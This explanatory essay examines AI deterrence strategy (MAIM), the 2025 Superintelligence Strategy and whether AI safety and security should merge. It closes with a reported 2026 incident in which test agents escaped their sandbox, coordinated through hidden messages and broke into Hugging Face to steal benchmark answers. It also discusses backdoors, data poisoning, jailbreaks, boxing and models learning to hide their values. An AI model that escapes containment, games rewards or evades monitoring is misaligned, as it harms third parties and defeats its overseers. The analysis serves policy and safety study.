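Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including certainty about who attacked and weapons that survive a first strike. They find that most of these features are missing or doubtful in the case of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the list applies to retaliation, whereas MAIM is about preemption. A saboteur does not need to survive an attack before acting, and a developer who fears sabotage may hold back without knowing who would carry it out. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

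The reply answers several items on the list, but it makes the comparison with the Cold War much less reassuring. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's inability to launch a successful first strike, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes the policy. The Iranian example is not very reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the US and China both have them.

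The American policy on cyberattacks can also support either side of the argument. Hendrycks and Khoja cite it as a vague threat that works. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar declaration from 2018 as a reason for China not to sabotage an American AI project, since the US might respond with nuclear weapons. If the US can deter sabotage in this way, China's threat of it will not hold the US back.

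### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

RAND published an early critique of the paper in March 2025. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observed that a state that halts its AI program ends up in much the same position as one that suffers sabotage, because both have lost the program. The threat of sabotage may therefore give a state little reason to halt.

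An illustrative calculation shows how serious the problem is. Let superintelligence be worth 100 to a state, let the attempt cost 5, and let rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. The expected gain is

0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5

The state gains nothing by stopping voluntarily, so it should race even though it will probably fail. To deter it, rivals must either sabotage the project successfully more than 95% of the time or add a penalty for failure. With a penalty worth 6, the expected gain would fall to 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4. But a penalty means hitting something other than the AI project, and Abecassis warns that this is the more dangerous kind of deterrence.

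Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. Whether the spending makes racing less attractive depends on how well the protection works. If the state spends another 5 and the chance of sabotage stays at 90%, its expected gain drops to zero. If the same spending lowers the chance to 80%, the gain rises to 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, which makes racing more attractive than before.

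Leaders may also be more cautious than the calculation assumes. Abecassis accepts that a high chance of losing a huge investment could deter them even if the expected gain is positive. And the prize is worth less to a leader who worries about losing control of superintelligence. Suppose a project that escapes sabotage has a 25% chance of ending in disaster, valued at −100. The average prize is then 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50, and the expected gain is 0.1 × 50 − 5 = 0. In this example, evidence that superintelligence is hard to control deters a leader as much as considerably better sabotage would. A leader who believes that engineers have solved how to control it has more reason to race.

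### Have governments taken it up?

CAIS has urged policymakers to implement the strategy. Mazarr, writing after the 2025 reply, saw little sign that either the US or China was thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

RAND's later proposals are nearly the opposite. Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and fortifying their data centers and preparing society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience and want to avoid disrupting American progress. These plans would make a war over AI less tempting. But they would do less to slow a reckless developer,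 and if that developer's AI escaped control, its fortified data centers would be harder for outsiders to shut down.

Delaney estimates MAIM's prospects by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the US will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. These probabilities are personal guesses, but they suggest that MAIM is plausible, though not established.

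According to Delaney, whether a delay would make the world safer depends on how likely the standoff is to end in nuclear war and how much the extra time improves the odds of aligning a superintelligence. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept a lot of military risk to get one, while someone who expects alignment to go well anyway would have little reason to. Delaney recommends some measures whichever view is right, including better verification methods and more research on alignment and robustness.

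## What happens to safety research when AI risk becomes a security matter?

Much of the 2021 research agenda reappears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) as part of a single subsection called "AI security". It comes in the chapter on nonproliferation, after the discussion of computer chips and stolen model weights. The term "AI security" usually refers to protection against attackers, but here it covers both people who misuse an AI and AIs that slip out of human control with no attacker involved.

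They recommend several layers of safeguards against misuse. Developers would train a model to refuse help with weapons, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt it when its internal activity relates to weapons. Companies would check their customers' identities, so that a working virologist could get answers that an anonymous account could not. Governments would run their own tests, because much knowledge about weapons is classified. The law would presume that a developer is partly responsible if someone uses its AI to cause great harm. They suggest this presumption as an alternative to licensing, because good practice can change every year and few agencies could keep up.

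The other half of the subsection mostly covers alignment and monitoring under a new name. Models pick up values in training that nobody programmed, and developers have two ways to change them. Output control rewards good behavior and penalizes bad behavior, but it might only teach a model to hide its values, as a psychopath might learn to lie better to a parole board. Representation control changes the model's internal activity directly. The authors think the two together give reasonable but imperfect control over current systems. They also list lie detectors, AIs that inspect each other's code, and "boxing", or cutting an AI off from the outside world.

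The paper's executive summary describes AI security only as measures against malicious use, so an official who reads no further will not learn that the term includes loss of control.

### What stayed and what changed

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Layered defenses | Four research areas, each covering for holes in the others | Model safeguards, identity checks, government tests and liability |
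| Help for decision-makers | ML tools that forecast events and raise overlooked considerations | AI forecasts for leaders, especially in a crisis |
| Cybersecurity | Research that is "clearly defensive" | Defense, plus more ways for states to attack AI projects |
| Human values | Models learn wellbeing, fairness and other values | Legal duties, and preferences voted on by a citizens' assembly |
| Kind of problem | Technical problems ready for research | "Not primarily a technical challenge" |
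| Main answer to losing control | Research on all four problems | For an intelligence recursion, deterrence |

Part of the difference comes from the readership, since a paper for governments naturally says more about what governments can do than a paper for machine learning researchers. The 2021 paper was for researchers, but it already said that policy work would be integral to safe deployment.

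Hendrycks's advice on cybersecurity changed between 2021 and 2025. In 2021 he and his colleagues encouraged researchers to work on defense because they feared attackers would gain the advantage. In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that states improve their ability to disable rival AI projects by cyberattack, so that they would have less reason to bomb data centers. They denied that they were advocating attacks, and compared themselves to Cold War analysts who described mutual destruction without wanting a nuclear war. The denial is fair about actual attacks, but they did recommend that states develop the means to carry them out.

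Some of the means of sabotage in the 2025 strategy were hazards on the 2021 list. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues described poisoned training data as one way to plant a backdoor, and they wanted researchers to find ways to detect backdoors. In 2025, they included data poisoning among the covert attacks that states could use. They also suggested that companies worry thieves by announcing, truthfully or as a bluff, that their own models contain backdoors. A reliable backdoor detector would have been a clear success under the 2021 agenda. It would still protect a hospital or a bank today, but it would also make one kind of sabotage less dependable, and a thief could use it to check a stolen model.

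The change on values is smaller than it looks. The 2021 paper wanted models to learn things that are hard to measure, such as wellbeing, and even proposed systems that could do philosophy at an expert level. The 2025 paper says that nobody needs to embed ethics in AI. It proposes three duties modeled on human law:

- An AI should take reasonable care not to cause legally relevant harm.
- It should not tell overt lies, a stricter rule than the law imposes on people.
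- It should be loyal to the person it works for and keep that person reasonably informed.

These have the advantage that societies already use something like them without agreeing on moral theory. But an AI that follows "the spirit of the law" has to interpret it, and in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues used the law as their example of how hard it is to write goals down, since people still have to work out the intent behind stacks of pages. The citizens' assembly has the same difficulty. Its members would deliberate and vote, and developers would train an AI to generalize from the results, which is still value learning. The assembly is a more legitimate way to decide whose values to learn, but the trained network can still be wrong about cases the assembly never discussed, and an AI that optimizes against the network can still find its errors.

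### Controlling an AI population

The claim that AI risk is "not primarily a technical challenge" relies on a distinction from planning theory between tame and wicked problems. A tame problem has clear boundaries and a test for success. A wicked problem is open-ended, has unclear requirements, and changes with each attempted solution. Hendrycks and colleagues classify research on making current AIs follow instructions as tame. They classify steering a population of AIs that keep designing their own successors as wicked, because the safeguards have to change as fast as the AIs do and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages.

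This is a good argument against expecting one permanent solution. It is a weaker argument for giving technical work a secondary place. Suppose each generation of AIs has a 99% chance of leaving the next one under human control, and that nobody can recover from a failure. Over 50 generations, the chance of keeping control throughout is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If better safeguards raise the figure for each generation to 99.9%, the chance becomes

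0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The numbers are invented, and a real process would not have the same risk at every step. But they show why small weaknesses in safeguards matter more in a recursion. Finding those weaknesses is the kind of technical research on the 2021 list.

In its overview of threats and responses, the 2025 paper lists deterrence, the threat of sabotage described earlier, as the response to loss of control over a recursion. The authors expect that a recursion at full speed would escape control by default, so they would prefer that nobody start one. They call such a project ill-advised for now, but list boxing, monitoring and control of the models' values for one that goes ahead anyway, with human review as the final safeguard. Human review would also slow the project to human speed, so a government in a race will be tempted to avoid it.

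Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar limit for AI. They fear that a race could push officials to accept a risk of 10% or more, which is at least 33,000 times Compton's figure.

Ideology, as well as rivalry, could lead someone to take such a gamble. The 2025 paper warned about ideological insiders, such as employees who might release a model's weights because they believe in open technology or think that AIs should be free. In September 2026, *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) extended the concern from leaks to the companies' own purposes. It warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, so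 in principle enough happy AIs could outweigh the loss of humanity. Vetting and restricted access can help against an employee who wants to leak a model, but they do little if the people who hold this view are in charge. Utilitarianism doesn't force this conclusion, however. The 2025 paper expresses doubt that anyone will soon know whether AIs are conscious, and a utilitarian who shares that doubt has a strong reason not to bet humanity on them. The size of the danger depends on how many people with authority hold the view and would act on it.

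### Should safety and security merge?

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, note that the 2021 paper places many security problems under safety, while some security specialists treat safety as part of security. They don't much mind which definition is adopted, but they worry that using the same word differently could leave out half the work by accident. For example, researchers might ask for "AI safety" regulation and mean it to include attacks, while officials who are used to separate rules for accidents and attacks write a law that covers only accidents.

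The two perspectives also lead people to measure different things. Someone studying accidents can often use past data to estimate how frequently they happen. Past data are a poor guide to attacks, as the flaw in the Go program KataGo showed, so a security engineer looks at the worst case. Qi and colleagues apply this distinction to jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards. Critics had dismissed early jailbreaks because the bomb-making advice they produced was useless. That was reasonable from a safety perspective, since little harm followed, but in security terms the safeguard had failed and would fail again when the model knew more. But training that a determined attacker can defeat may still prevent many accidents.

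Nuclear power offers a precedent for dividing safety from security. Governments negotiated the two separately, and the fields developed different laws and habits of sharing information. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more recently suggested that they would benefit from working together.

Lin and colleagues, whose checksum example appeared earlier, want a precise boundary between safety and security. They accept that a security breach can cause a safety failure, and vice versa. But the checksum and the secret key are different tools, and building one when the other is needed wastes the effort. A clear boundary also makes claims easier to check. If a company says only that its model is "safe", a customer can't tell whether anyone tried to attack it.

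Some research involves both safety and security. A US National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries. But according to the 2021 paper's discussion of proxy gaming, an AI can exploit errors in a learned reward function much as an attacker would. A proposal to defend against that would use security methods to prevent an accident, so it is unclear whether a safety program or a security program should fund it. Qi and colleagues therefore have the better case on funding and regulation, though Lin and colleagues' distinction is still useful for deciding what to test.

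Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, make a different objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Their objection concerns risk thresholds, the levels of harm a society will accept from a technology. Thresholds dating back to the first nuclear risk analyses still govern safety-critical and defense systems. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations use a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify looser thresholds. They say that vague new terms then replace established safety methods, militaries adopt AI faster than those methods would allow, and the public gets no say in how much risk to life is acceptable.

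The 2025 strategy gives Khlaaf and West some support. Hendrycks and colleagues want militaries to bring AI into command and control, and suggest that human approval of every minor engagement may matter less than approval of severe or escalatory attacks. Before accepting that, a safety engineer would want to know how often the AI errs in minor engagements. But Compton's limit is strict, and Hendrycks and colleagues blame arms races for making governments reckless. Khlaaf and West are most persuasive about systems that armies are already buying. Their argument is less helpful for a recursion, because established methods depend heavily on experience with similar systems, and there is none.

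### A change of name in Britain

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus more on crime and national security, would have a team studying criminal misuse with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope.

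Each side was right about a different part of the institute's work. The institute continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. But under its new name, its work no longer included bias. Qi and colleagues had listed bias as a safety concern in 2024, alongside self-driving cars that hit pedestrians and AIs that go rogue, because all three are harms that a system does to the world around it. "Superintelligence Strategy" likewise kept loss of control when it treated AI risk as a security matter. Harms that are unintended, ordinary and spread over many people are harder to fit under that heading, because they don't look like threats to a nation.

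### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 was both an accident and a break-in. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. AI agents running on the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

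Hugging Face's staff and AI agents stopped the intrusion. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and at first did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The intruding agents had downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and said it needed better alignment, better protection during tests and better monitoring.

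A later technical report by OpenAI shows how many chances there had been to stop it:

- **May:** Agents in separate training runs began leaving each other messages through an internal service, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed.
- **June 27:** A security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- **July 5:** Responders found that the internal service was compromised and took it offline. Testing resumed on July 7.
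- **July 8–13:** Agents found another way out and broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 19–20:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity, connected it to the break-in and told Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the intrusion on July 16.

In the terms of 2021, this was proxy gaming. The score was supposed to measure hacking skill, and agents could raise it by stealing the answers instead of solving the problems. The theft also demonstrated that skill. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended. The test did tell them to exploit software, but nobody had permitted them to attack this target.

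A safety investigation would examine why the agents went so far for a test score. OpenAI's report points to reward hacking and to persistence, which is useful in long tasks but can make misbehavior worse. Training may also have contributed. In May some agents received tasks that were impossible without files they could not reach, and the prototype agents that devised a new message system in July had trained while the earlier system was available. A security investigation would start with the isolation, the alerts and the shared access that let agents in different tests help each other. The agents' motives mattered little at first to Hugging Face, whose defenders had to remove an intruder.

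Lin and colleagues could point out that OpenAI's report separates its lessons for security from its lessons for alignment, and that the two sets lead to different fixes. But one finding under alignment is that the monitoring OpenAI uses on its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe, and a security team would call that intrusion detection. Information also seems to have been shared poorly inside the company, since one team had seen the agents' messages in May, yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand their significance. That supports Qi and colleagues, who also describe how a security failure can lead to a safety failure. In this case, a safety failure led to a security failure when an AI's unintended behavior at one company became an attack on another.

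An investigator who followed Khlaaf and West would ask who judged the risk of continuing acceptable on June 27, and again on July 7, two days after responders had found a serious compromise. The investigator would also ask what limit they applied and whether anyone outside the company had a say, since the company had an interest in finishing the test. Hugging Face bore much of the risk and had no part in either decision.

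The incident fits badly into the 2025 paper's list of threats. Hendrycks and colleagues assign "unleashed AI agents" to nonproliferation, assuming that some individual sets them loose. Here nobody did, no terrorist had obtained the model, and no state was attempting a recursion. The relevant advice, on boxing and monitoring, is in the technical part of the AI security subsection. The paper's strategy of deterrence could make such an accident more dangerous. Tracing the attack to OpenAI took several days, even though both companies were cooperating. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI project, China might have mistaken the accident for the covert sabotage that states should expect under the strategy.
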